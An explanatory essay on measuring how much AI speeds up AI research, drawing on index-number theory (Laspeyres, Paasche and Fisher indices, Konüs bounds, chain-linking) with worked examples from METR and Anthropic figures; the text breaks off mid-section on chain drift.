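# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research when the research tasks keep changing

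## What is being measured, and why changing tasks spoil the measurement

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. AI companies now give a growing share of this work to their own models, which write code, run experiments and look for mistakes. Companies, outside evaluators and governments want to know how much this speeds up the research. Uplift is the general term for the factor by which AI increases what a person or team gets done in a given time. A team with an uplift of 2 gets twice as much done as it would without AI.

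Records from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, show why the speedup factor is hard to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By the third quarter, the average was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Neither figure shows how much faster Anthropic's research runs, and Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had staff inside the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They estimated a speedup of around 2 in the pace at which the models improve, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, according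 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, and that Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

Counting code more accurately would solve only part of the problem. An Anthropic engineer in 2026 mostly directs Claude and reviews the code it writes, and takes on jobs that nobody would have started in 2024. Because the two years' output differs in kind, dividing one by the other does not measure how much faster the work has become.

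### What AI researchers do all day

There is no agreed list of the tasks that make up AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, notes how little data there is and roughly divides the work into scientist tasks (hypotheses, priorities, puzzling results) and engineer tasks (code, bugs, datasets, keeping experiments running). Most projects still follow the same broad steps. Researchers choose a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics, then design an experiment and write the code for it. They run the experiment, which at large scale means spreading it over many machines and watching for failures. Then they analyse the results, decide whether to believe them, and pick the next question. They also spend time reading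 other people's work and explaining their own.

When AI takes over one of these steps, people move to the others. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect that researchers may shift towards checking that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly. Anthropic says a similar shift is already under way among its staff, who now spend almost no time writing code and running experiments, though this still uses computing power. Their work becomes choosing which experiments are worth running. If people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it, review will limit how fast the work proceeds.

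So timing the coding step alone can show an enormous gain while the project as a whole moves only somewhat faster. How much faster depends on what "the project as a whole" means, and people regularly mix up several different quantities when they discuss this publicly.

### Four quantities that share the word "speedup"

Time saved on a task is the narrowest of them. If a script that took five hours now takes one, the speedup on that script is 5. Serial researcher uplift covers the whole job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, defines it as the factor by which all researchers would have to work faster, at everything, to match the effect of AI. He distinguishes it from parallel uplift, which compares the effect of AI to that of having more researchers. Adding researchers generally helps less than speeding them up, because more people can't shorten a chain of experiments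 in which each depends on the result of the last.

R&D speedup is a broader measure, the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress, taking into account computing power and other inputs. It is normally lower than researcher uplift because faster researchers still have to wait for the same machines. Another measure, the change over time in the rate of progress, compares this year's pace with an earlier year's, whatever caused the difference.

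A hypothetical team illustrates the gaps. Its members work 40 hours a week, 20 of them on code, and for now they always need code and other work in the same proportion. AI speeds up only the coding. A rough formula for the overall pace, which Kwa borrows from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is researcher uplift to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45.

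| Case | Speedup on coding | Serial researcher uplift | R&D speedup | Change in pace since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes coding 5 times faster | 5 | 1.67 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| AI makes coding 10 times faster | 10 | 1.82 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Coding 5 times faster, computing power tripled | 5 | 1.67 | 1.32 | 2.17 |
| No AI, computing power tripled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.64 |

If AI makes coding five times faster, the team's old 40-hour week, with 20 hours of coding and 20 of other work, takes 4 + 20 = 24 hours, an uplift of 40/24 = 1.67. Doubling the speed of coding again saves only two more hours. Even instant coding would leave the 20 hours of other work, so this team's uplift can never exceed 2. Tripling the computing power raises the change in pace from 1.32 to 2.17, even though AI's own contribution stays the same. But if each further improvement to the models took a third more research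 than the last, a team with an R&D speedup of 1.32 would see no change in its pace of progress, and an observer with only the trend line would conclude that AI had done nothing.

Researchers do not keep code and other work in fixed proportion, and Anthropic's code figure is evidence of that. Kwa points out that a team that spent half its time on code and kept the mix fixed could at most double its code output, however fast coding became. Anthropic's output rose eightfold, so the mix has changed. Kwa therefore assumes that extra code can partly substitute for other work. On the simplest such assumption, with half of researchers' time going to code before AI and no gain elsewhere, eight times the code gives a researcher uplift of the square root of 8, or 2.83. Greenblatt's formula converts this to an R&D speedup of 1.77. The same company in the same quarter can thus have an eightfold increase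 in code, a researcher uplift of 2.83 and an R&D speedup of 1.77. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which several of Kwa's colleagues doubt.

Commentators often treat a change in the pace of research over time as if it were the total speedup from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sums up METR's finding as acceleration "on the order of a 2x speedup". METR's figure is a change relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had chatbots and, from February 2025, the coding agent Claude Code. METR also guesses that AI accounts for only about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of that increase, and without the added help the pace would now be 1.2. The speedup due to newer AI would then be 2 divided by 1.2, or about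 1.7. The older tools' contribution during the baseline years would come on top of that, but nobody has determined how large it was.

A staff poll is similarly hard to interpret. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers put their output with the model Claude Mythos Preview at a median of around four times what they would manage with no AI, on projects they would have pursued anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It has also said that doubling its overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contrasts with the poll. By Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold researcher uplift would already be enough, since 4 to the power 0.55 is 2.14. We can't tell from the published numbers what explains the difference. The respondents may have overestimated or had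 something narrower than their whole job in mind, or Anthropic may believe that researchers' speed matters much less to progress than Greenblatt does.

### Hours as prices

Economists face this problem when they measure how much a price cut benefits a household. When the price of chicken halves, the household buys more chicken and perhaps less beef, so economists have to compare two different shopping baskets.

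Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, argues that AI poses the same question with hours in place of money. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), he asks how much more a person produces overall when AI speeds them up by some factor on tasks that fill some share of the day. The answer depends on how people change their spending when prices change, which economists have studied for a century. In the model from *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a person can do any of *n* tasks. Task *j* takes *t<sub>j</sub>* hours each time, and the person has *T* hours in all. The person chooses how many times to do each task, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>*, to get the most value, *u*(*x*), from those hours. The hours a task takes are its price, the total hours are the person's income, and the list of tasks with their quantities is the basket. A coding agent cuts the hours that some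 tasks take, which is like a steep discount on some of the goods.

The analogy shows why a single speedup needs weights. If AI makes one task 20 times faster and another 1.25 times faster, the average could fall almost anywhere between the two, depending on the weight each task gets. In a made-up example, a researcher used to run four experiments a week at 10 hours each. A dashboard, a page of live charts for following an experiment, would also have taken 10 hours, so the researcher never built one. With AI, an experiment takes 8 hours and a dashboard takes half an hour. The researcher now runs four experiments in 32 hours and builds sixteen dashboards in the remaining 8.

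All of this week's output would previously have taken 200 hours, which gives an uplift of 5. The experiments alone take 32 hours instead of 40, which gives an uplift of 1.25. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures what the research gained, which is the value of the sixteen dashboards to it.

Statisticians can weigh consumer goods by what people spend on them, because a shopper who pays three times as much for one item as for another presumably values the last unit bought about three times as much. Research results mostly have no such price. An AI company uses its experiments itself instead of selling them one at a time. Many fail, and the ones that work go into a model months later alongside many others, so even the people who ran them may not know what each contributed.

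Researchers' own use of time offers a substitute, since the hours they spend on a task indicate how much they value it. But this depends on their judgement. METR (2026), in a less formal note on the same model, warns that people divide their time according to the speedup they believe they get, which may differ from the actual speedup. They may also be learning a new tool because they hope it will be useful later. Kwa adds that writing code with AI is fun, and that people may do more of it than the research needs. The alternative is to ask people about value directly, as METR (2026) did in a survey of AI use at work. The survey asked for the change in value as well as in speed, and defined value as whatever respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. METR thinks this comes closer to what matters but admits that respondents find it harder to think about.

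### How the tasks change

The mix of tasks changes, the quality of a task's result changes, and entirely new tasks appear. Each change spoils a simple comparison for a different reason, and economists have had to find a separate remedy for each.

The mix of tasks can shift, much as shoppers buy more chicken when it gets cheaper. Engineers now type less and review more. A measure based on the 2024 mix therefore counts hours for work that people have largely stopped doing, while one based on the 2026 mix includes AI savings on work that nobody used to do in such amounts.

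The quality of work can change while the task keeps its name, just as a telephone in 2026 is a very different product from one in 1996. Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. AI may also use more lines than a person would for the same function, and if so, part of the growth in code is padding. Counting tasks can also understate the growth in output. An experiment that now includes thorough checks is better than the quick version a tired researcher would have settled for, but each counts as one experiment.

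New tasks are the hardest to measure, because there is no earlier record of how long they took without AI. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Dividing four years by the time Claude took gives a very large uplift. But no one at Anthropic had been willing to spend four years on those errors, which suggests that fixing them was worth less than four years of work, though clearly worth something. Kwa gives smaller examples from METR, such as charting every dependency between the tasks in a project, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Cunningham and Whitfill call such a task a Cadillac task when people do it only because AI made it quick and the time saved far exceeds the value gained.

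The lines between these changes are blurry. Those 800 fixes are a new task if described as "clearing a backlog no person would touch", but more of an old one if described as "fixing bugs". METR's note acknowledges that economics has no standard way to divide work into tasks, so any measured uplift will depend partly on how finely someone divides the work.

### What hangs on the answer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company must do as its models grow more capable, attaches consequences to one of these quantities. One of its thresholds is dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which Anthropic has described as a sustained doubling of the overall pace of its progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible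 that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Europa Press, Anthropic said in its filing that it might imminently meet the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration, based on its expectations for future models.

The choice of quantity matters as much as the measurement. Growth in computing power does not count towards a threshold for acceleration caused by AI. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52, AI's own contribution would only just reach 2, but research would be moving 5.1 times as fast. The 5.1 is the relevant number for anyone worried about how long people have to notice a dangerous capability and respond.

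That worry is the main reason governments are interested. Toner and colleagues describe a possible future in which research speeds up enormously inside a few companies and outsiders see little of it until the resulting systems are in use. Chan and colleagues list decisions that need data sooner: what companies should have to report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in the research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. The companies may not have the data in time either. Anthropic warned investors that its measurements of the pace lag, and that it might recognise a large acceleration only after it had happened.

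## Old tasks, new tasks and value: the index-number theory of uplift

The researcher who built sixteen dashboards had an uplift of 5 by one calculation and 1.25 by another. Under certain conditions, the gain in the value of the week's work in Cunningham and Whitfill's model is between those two numbers. This result is about a century old, and economists know a good deal about when it doesn't hold.

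The person in the model has the same number of hours to fill before and after AI arrives. Write *t*⁰ for the hours a task takes without AI and *t*¹ for the hours it takes with AI. Write *x*⁰ and *x*¹ for how many times the person does the task before and after. (The raised numbers mark the period and are not powers.) Adding up over all tasks gives two measures:

old-task uplift = Σ *t*⁰*x*⁰ ÷ Σ *t*¹*x*⁰

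new-task uplift = Σ *t*⁰*x*¹ ÷ Σ *t*¹*x*¹

Old-task uplift and new-task uplift both divide the hours a basket of tasks would take without AI by the hours it would take with AI, and they differ only in which tasks are in the basket. Someone who claims to do 16 hours of work in an 8-hour day with AI is reporting a new-task uplift of 2.

Price statisticians have used the same two ratios since the nineteenth century. The Laspeyres index (1871) is the cost of the old basket of goods at new prices divided by its cost at old prices. The Paasche index (1874) is the same ratio for the new basket. For research tasks, hours take the place of prices. A speedup lowers the hours, so old-task uplift is 1 divided by the Laspeyres index and new-task uplift is 1 divided by the Paasche index. If last year's tasks now take three quarters of the time, the Laspeyres index is 0.75 and old-task uplift is 1.33.

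Value uplift is harder to define. If value comes in natural units, such as profit or the number of papers, value uplift is the value of the new basket divided by the value of the old one. Often people can only rank baskets, in which case value uplift is the fewest hours needed to reach a given level of value without AI, divided by the fewest needed to reach it with AI. This ratio can depend on the level chosen. Cunningham and Whitfill prove that all versions of value uplift are equal if value scales proportionately, meaning that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much.

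### Why the value lies in between

METR illustrates the model with a software engineer who works eight hours a day on documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Each takes an hour without AI, and the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still writes four documents but now completes eight pull requests.

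With AI, the old day's work takes six hours instead of eight, so old-task uplift is 8/6, or 1.33. The engineer could have used the two spare hours to do a third more of everything. If value is proportional to output, that day would be worth 1.33 times the old one. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests instead, so this basket must be worth at least as much, and value uplift is at least 1.33.

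New-task uplift gives the upper limit. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours instead of 8, so new-task uplift is 12/8, or 1.5. Before AI, the engineer could have done two thirds of that work in an ordinary day but chose other work, so two thirds of it can't have been worth more than the old day's work. All of it is therefore worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old day's work.

Economists call this a revealed-preference argument because it infers what people value from the options they pass up. It needs no formula for value. To find where the gain falls between the limits, METR assumes that value is the square root of documents times pull requests. The old day is then worth √(4 × 4) = 4 and the new one √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a value uplift of 1.41.

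The gap between the limits widens as the speedup grows. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour with or without AI. Old-task uplift is 1.67, value uplift is 2.24 and new-task uplift is 3.

The Russian economist A. A. Konüs, who worked at the Conjuncture Institute in Moscow, published the argument for consumers and prices in 1924. Diewert and Zelenyuk (2023), in *On the problem of the purchasing power of money*, credit him with the idea of a true cost-of-living index, which divides the cost of reaching a fixed level of satisfaction at new prices by the cost of reaching it at old prices. Most economists outside Russia knew the paper only through quotations until *Econometrica* printed a translation in 1939.

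### Averaging the two bounds

*The Ottawa Group after 30 Years*, a retrospective on an international group of price statisticians, describes the Laspeyres and Paasche formulas, which use the old and new baskets respectively, as equally plausible. It recommends an evenly weighted average of the two for anyone who needs a single number. The best-known such average is the Fisher index, the square root of their product. The same average of old-task and new-task uplift gives exactly the right answer in both of METR's examples.

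That follows from the value formula. The engineer in these examples always spends half the day on each kind of work. If AI makes pull requests β times faster, old-task uplift is 2β/(β + 1) and new-task uplift is (β + 1)/2. Their product is β, so their geometric mean is √β. The value uplift is also √β, since the engineer produces β times as many pull requests and the same number of documents.

The Fisher index is exact if value is the square root of a weighted sum of quantities multiplied together in pairs, and √(documents × pull requests) is about the simplest case. Konüs and the mathematician S. S. Byushgens first worked out this general rule in 1926, and Diewert (2021) sets it out in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*. The index is practical because nobody has to estimate the weights. For other smooth value functions that scale proportionately, it is a good approximation when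 the two baskets are fairly close.

AI can make them differ greatly. The last two rows of this table extend METR's example to an engineer who cares more about documents. Value is now documents to the power ¾ times pull requests to the power ¼, so the engineer spends six hours on documents and two on pull requests.

| Speedup on pull requests | Old-task uplift | Value uplift | New-task uplift | Fisher average |
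|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times, equal weights | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| 5 times, equal weights | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 5 times, documents weigh more | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| 100 times, documents weigh more | 1.33 | 3.16 | 25.75 | 5.85 |

At a speedup of 5, the Fisher average is 6 percent too high, which would hardly matter next to the other uncertainties, but at a speedup of 100 it is nearly double the true figure. This is one reason to compare periods that are close together, before the basket of tasks has changed much.

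### Cadillac tasks

A single unusual task can make new-task uplift almost meaningless. Suppose the engineer in METR's first example drops one of the eight pull requests and uses the half hour to have AI build a project that would take 100 hours by hand. Without AI, the day's four documents, seven pull requests and project would take 4 + 7 + 100 = 111 hours, so new-task uplift rises from 1.5 to 111/8, or about 14. Old-task uplift stays at 1.33 because the project was not one of the old tasks.

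The bounds still hold, but they now show only that the engineer's day is worth between 1.33 and 14 times what it was. The Fisher average is 4.3, but there is no good reason to believe it. What the engineer gave up is a better guide. The project replaced one pull request, so it was worth at least that much, and value uplift is at least 1.41, the figure for the day without the project. If the project is worth as much as a whole day's work before AI, value uplift is 2.3. For value uplift to be near 14, the project would have to be worth about twelve and a half of those days, or 100 hours of work, in which case the engineer would have had good reason to do it by hand.

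Cunningham and Whitfill explain the gap with a demand curve, which shows how many times a person would do a task depending on how many hours it takes. The gain from making the task faster is the area under the curve between the old time and the new one. Old-task uplift replaces that area with a rectangle as wide as the old quantity, and new-task uplift uses one as wide as the new quantity.

The sixteen dashboards would have taken 10 hours each and now take half an hour. Suppose the researcher would build none if each took more than two hours, and that the number rises steadily to sixteen as the time falls to half an hour. The gain is a triangle with an area of ½ × 1.5 × 16, or 12 hours of the researcher's time. The new-task rectangle overstates this gain at 9.5 × 16, or 152 hours, and the old-task rectangle understates it at zero.

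One of the two economists describes how he began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had already cut the time a good deal, but not enough for him to start. Months of work now take minutes. He and his co-author consider the productivity gain modest, even though it feels enormous, because he had done almost no such work before, which is evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the time they took to build. They suggest that tasks like these may partly explain why workers report being two to ten times more productive while GDP growth remains modest.

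Anthropic found in a staff survey that 27 percent of the work its employees did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including interactive dashboards and exploratory work that wasn't worth doing by hand. Some of this work may be very valuable. An exploratory experiment that nobody would have spent a week on before AI can still turn up something important, which the person who skipped it couldn't have known. The revealed-preference argument limits only the value people expected a task to have, and in research that can differ greatly from its actual value.

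### Elasticity of substitution and Hulten's theorem

Where value uplift falls between the bounds depends on how readily one kind of work can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written ε. If a task takes 1 percent less time relative to other tasks, people do about ε percent more of it relative to them. At an elasticity of zero, the tasks are perfect complements and people always need them in the same proportion. At a very high elasticity, either task can replace the other and people move all their time to whichever is faster.

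If AI makes tasks that took a share *s* of the day β times faster, and the elasticity stays constant, the value uplift is

((1 − *s*) + *s* × β<sup>ε − 1</sup>)<sup>1/(ε − 1)</sup>

The table below shows some of Cunningham's results. The last column uses the 10 percent share from the day after AI arrived instead of the day before.

| Elasticity | Gain: 1.1 times faster on 50% of old time | Gain: 5 times faster on 10% of old time | Gain: 5 times faster on 10% of new time |
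|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 40.0% | 8.7% |

The elasticity barely affects the estimated uplift when the speedup is small, but changes it more than fourfold when the speedup is large. The direction of this effect depends on when the time share was measured. A survey that finds people spending 10 percent of their time on AI-assisted tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much time they spent on those tasks before they used AI.

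One can calculate the elasticity, ε, from both shares. When AI makes a task β times faster, the ratio of hours spent on it to hours spent on everything else is multiplied by β<sup>ε − 1</sup>. Time on the task therefore rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) derives the same rule for workers who become more skilled at part of their job, and calls it Jevons' paradox for knowledge work. The name comes from the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led to more coal use.

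The hypothetical team from the earlier table spent 20 of its 40 hours on code. If coding became five times faster and the team kept its tasks in fixed proportion, coding would shrink to a sixth of its time and the uplift would be 1.67. If coding instead grew to 60 percent of the week, the ratio of coding time to other time would rise from 1 to 1.5, which implies an elasticity of 1.25 and an uplift of 2.42. The bounds in this case are 1.67 and 3.4.

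Many economists avoid estimating an elasticity by using Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, the percentage gain in output from a small speedup is the percentage speedup multiplied by the share of time the task took. People who divide their time well already get about as much from the last hour of one task as from the last hour of another. Moving a few minutes between tasks therefore adds almost nothing, and the gain comes almost entirely from the time saved. For larger speedups, economists usually apply the theorem in logarithms, which makes the uplift β to the power *s* and is equivalent to assuming an elasticity of exactly 1.

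If AI speeds up tasks that take a tenth of the day by a factor of five, this method gives a productivity gain of 17.5 percent, whether the true gain is 8.7 percent or 40 percent. Tamkin and McCrory rely on this method for their estimate that Claude raises productivity by about 17 percent.

Cunningham's example of his own literature reviews shows how much the assumption can matter. Suppose he uses ChatGPT to do reviews in five minutes a day that would otherwise take eight hours. Measured by the hours the work would have taken without ChatGPT, his output has doubled. But if he already spent five minutes a day on reviews before ChatGPT and got much less out of them, the elasticity is 1 and the formula gives a gain of about 5 percent.

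A single elasticity may not be enough for changes this large. Cunningham imagines a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99 percent. The benefit is close to nothing when measured by what people spent on gold before. But if they end up spending 1 percent of their income on gold objects, they look twice as rich when measured with the new basket. Gold could replace steel in many uses if it were cheap enough, but nobody makes that switch at today's prices, so we can't tell from today's purchases how readily people would. An elasticity estimated from modest coding speedups in 2024 could be just as uninformative about agents that finish a month's work overnight.

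### When the bounds fail

Proportionate scaling is the assumption most likely to fail even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose the engineer's team needs four pull requests a day to keep its product running and has almost no use for a fifth. When AI halves the time each one takes, the engineer still does four, which now takes two hours, and spends the other six hours on documents. Old-task uplift is 8/6, or 1.33, as before. But the new day of six documents and four pull requests would take only 10 hours without AI, so new-task uplift is 10/8, or 1.25, which puts the supposed upper bound below the lower bound.

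The engineer has still chosen well, but there is no single value uplift. Reaching the old level of value takes 1.33 times as long without AI as with it, and reaching the new level takes 1.25 times as long. In general, old-task uplift is a lower bound for the gain measured at the old level, and new-task uplift is an upper bound for the gain measured at the new level. Konüs proved that at some level in between, the true gain lies between old-task and new-task uplift, whichever of them is larger. Economists misread his result often enough that the American economist Henry Schultz wrote an article about the misunderstanding, published in *Econometrica* alongside the 1939 translation.

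Diewert notes that evidence on household spending contradicts proportionate scaling, since people who become richer don't buy proportionally more of everything, though he thinks the assumption is probably acceptable within narrow groups of goods. The cause of a change in spending can also matter a lot. In *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, Baqaee and Burstein study Baumol's cost disease, the drag on growth as spending shifts towards industries whose productivity hardly improves. They find that it matters twice as much for welfare when rising incomes or changing tastes cause the shift as when people are responding to prices. Similarly, AI researchers may spend more of their week checking results because faster coding produces more to check, or because they now have time for a standard of care they always wanted, and a record of their hours would look the same in both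 cases.

Mistaken beliefs about the speedup can also reverse the order, and there is good evidence that people hold them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. According to METR, the developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. People also act on such beliefs. In a later experiment, METR (2026) found that 30 to 50 percent of developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

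Suppose AI halves the time an engineer needs for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes it makes pull requests seven times faster and does nothing for documents. With an elasticity of 2 and equal weights, the engineer spends seven hours of the day on pull requests and one on documents, and finishes seven pull requests and two documents. Old-task uplift is 1.33, new-task uplift is 1.13, and value uplift is only 1.03. New-task uplift is now below old-task uplift, and value uplift is below both, because the engineer has moved time away from the one task where AI helps.

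Learning has a similar effect, though for better reasons. Someone who spends a month practising on tasks where AI is still clumsy will have a low new-task uplift for that month, and any benefit will appear later. Diewert discusses a related problem with shoppers who stock up during a sale. Their purchases over a few days are a poor measure of what they consume, so he recommends comparing months or quarters. Researchers who use a new model to build a year's worth of tools in one week would distort a weekly comparison in the same way.

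Even well-informed people may pursue something other than the value their employer wants to measure. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey-based study of workers, finds that the time AI saves goes mainly into leisure at work and a different mix of tasks. The bounds would still apply to what those workers care about, including how pleasant the day is, but not to the company's research progress, and the theory doesn't show how much the two differ.

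The way work is divided into tasks can also make the calculation wrong, even when people choose perfectly. METR points out that people may switch between tasks within a category, towards the ones AI speeds up most. Suppose the engineer's four original pull requests were all difficult ones that AI can't speed up. With AI, the engineer does three of those, which still take an hour each, plus ten trivial ones that take six minutes each instead of an hour. An analyst who sees only "pull requests" counts thirteen finished in four hours. Without AI they would have taken thirteen hours, so the analyst calculates a speedup of 3.25. Applying that to the old day gives an old-task uplift of 1.53. The true figure is 1, since none of the old tasks has become faster. The gain in value may be tiny, in which case the analyst's lower bound on it is far too high.

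A finer list of tasks would help in that case, but a task may not have a single fixed time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of connected steps, in which the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI also does the steps next to it. If AI writes some code and a person tests it, the person first has to read and understand the code, which nobody has to do if AI handles both steps. The hours that AI saves on testing therefore depend on who wrote the code, and a table with one fixed time per task can't record that.

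## Chain-linking: updating the basket of tasks step by step

Pre-AI task times become a worse guide to research with every new model. Suppose a researcher who can now build a dashboard in half an hour skips half an hour of code review to build one more. The two uses of that half hour must be worth about the same, or the researcher would have switched earlier. But measured in pre-AI time, the dashboard counts as 10 hours of work, so measured output rises by nine and a half hours even though the value of the work has barely changed. The pre-AI basket also becomes outdated as people stop doing the tasks in it.

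Chain-linking means comparing each period only with the next, using an updated basket of tasks each time, and multiplying the results. If autumn's tools make the work 1.2 times as fast as summer's did, and winter's make it 1.3 times as fast as autumn's, the chained uplift from summer to winter is 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56. Each link can use the older basket, the newer one, or the Fisher average of the results from both.

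### How falling computer prices distorted American GDP

Real GDP is a country's output adjusted for price changes. For decades the United States calculated it by valuing every year's output at the prices of a single base year. New-task uplift is the same calculation for a person with a fixed number of working hours, since it values the tasks they do now at the hours those tasks used to take. Both calculations overstate the gain from goods that have become much cheaper or tasks that have become much quicker.

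Computers made this a serious problem. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (1995), which compiles the figures, noted that a small mainframe computer might have cost $800,000 in 1977, more than 18 times the price of a new house. By 1995, one of the same capacity could cost as little as $30,000, less than a quarter of the price of a house. A statistician using 1977 prices would still have counted it as worth more than 18 houses.

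*A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan 2000), a Federal Reserve paper on the US national accounts, calculates how fast the economy grew in 1998 using different base years. Growth was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices.

The agency used to deal with this by moving the base year forward every few years. That improved the recent figures but made the older ones worse, because the new prices were even further from those people had paid at the time. Each move also revised past growth rates. Steindel's *Chain-weighting* illustrates the effect of the base year with an economy that makes only potato chips and computers. Every five years the number of computers doubles and their price halves, while chip production and prices rise slowly. Over fifteen years this economy grows by 253 percent at the first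 year's prices and by 53 percent at the last year's. Steindel then averages the growth rates at the opening and closing prices of each five-year period and compounds the results. This simple chain gives growth of 108 percent.

In 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis switched to chained Fisher indices, which average each year's growth at the previous year's prices and at the current year's, and multiply the years together. The Bureau had estimated beforehand that its old method, with 1987 as the base year, understated growth by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year between 1959 and 1987 and overstated it by 0.6 points in 1993 and 1994. It found no significant distortion from 1987 to 1992, close to the base year. The Bureau's *Survey of Current Business* (1996) reported that the revision raised growth for 1959–87 from 3.1 to 3.4 percent a year, all of it due to the new index. For 1987–94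 the new index lowered growth by 0.2 points a year, but other corrections offset half of that. In the expansion of 1991–95 the switch lowered measured growth by 0.5 points a year, and *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP* (Landefeld and Grimm, 2000) attributes about three fifths of that reduction to computer prices.

Some critics complained that the lower figures would hide a boom in high technology. Steindel replied that simply moving the base year to 1992 would also have lowered the figures, and that getting a higher growth rate is a poor reason to keep using old prices.

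These distortions came from computers, which made up a small part of American spending and whose price fell by about 17 percent a year in the mid-1980s. Coding took up a much larger share of an AI researcher's week than computers did of American spending, and the hours it needs have probably fallen faster than computer prices did. A fixed table of hours could therefore distort AI research figures much more.

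### Adding links to METR's example

In METR's second example, the time needed for a pull request falls from five hours to one, while a document always takes one hour. Comparing only the start and end gives bounds of 1.67 and 3.00. Chaining the example is a new illustration and requires a record from some point in between.

Suppose someone also recorded the engineer's day when a pull request took √5 (about 2.24) hours. The engineer still spent half the day on each kind of work, so they finished four documents and 1.79 pull requests. Between the start and this midpoint, old-task uplift is 1.38 and new-task uplift is 1.62. The second link starts from the midpoint's basket and gives the same two ratios. Multiplying the links gives chained bounds of 1.91 and 2.62, and the gap between them is a little over half what it was without chaining.

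| Number of equal links | Chained old-task uplift | True value uplift | Chained new-task uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 2.42 |
| 12 | 2.18 | 2.24 | 2.30 |

The bounds would meet as the links became ever shorter. Economists call the result a Divisia index, which a Brookings Institution glossary (2018) defines as a theoretical index in continuous time.

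The Fisher average is already exact in this example. Chaining improves it most where a direct comparison is far off. For the engineer who cared more about documents and whose pull requests became 100 times faster, the direct comparison gave a Fisher average of 5.85, when the true value was 3.16. Chaining with two equal links reduces it to 4.19, four links to 3.45, and eight to 3.24.

Chaining also removes much of the exaggeration caused by Cadillac tasks. Suppose again that the researcher with the sixteen dashboards would build none while each takes two hours or more, and that we add a link when a dashboard takes two hours and an experiment already takes eight. At that link, the researcher spends the whole week on five experiments. Dashboards are not in the basket, so the drop in their time from 10 hours to two is not counted. New-task uplift is 1.25 on the first link and 1.6 on the second,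 when dashboards drop from two hours to half an hour. Multiplying these gives a chained upper bound of 2 instead of 5, while the lower bound stays at 1.25.

All these chained bounds assume that people want the same things throughout. If a team's priorities change, each link measures the gain by the priorities of its own time, and the product of the links may not describe progress towards any one goal.

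### Chain drift

Adding more links helps while the hours per task keep falling, but it can do harm when they go up and down. In METR's milder example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from an hour to half an hour. The engineer goes from four pull requests a day to eight, and writes four documents a day throughout. If the company then withdraws the tool, a pull request takes an hour again and the engineer goes back to four pull requests a day.

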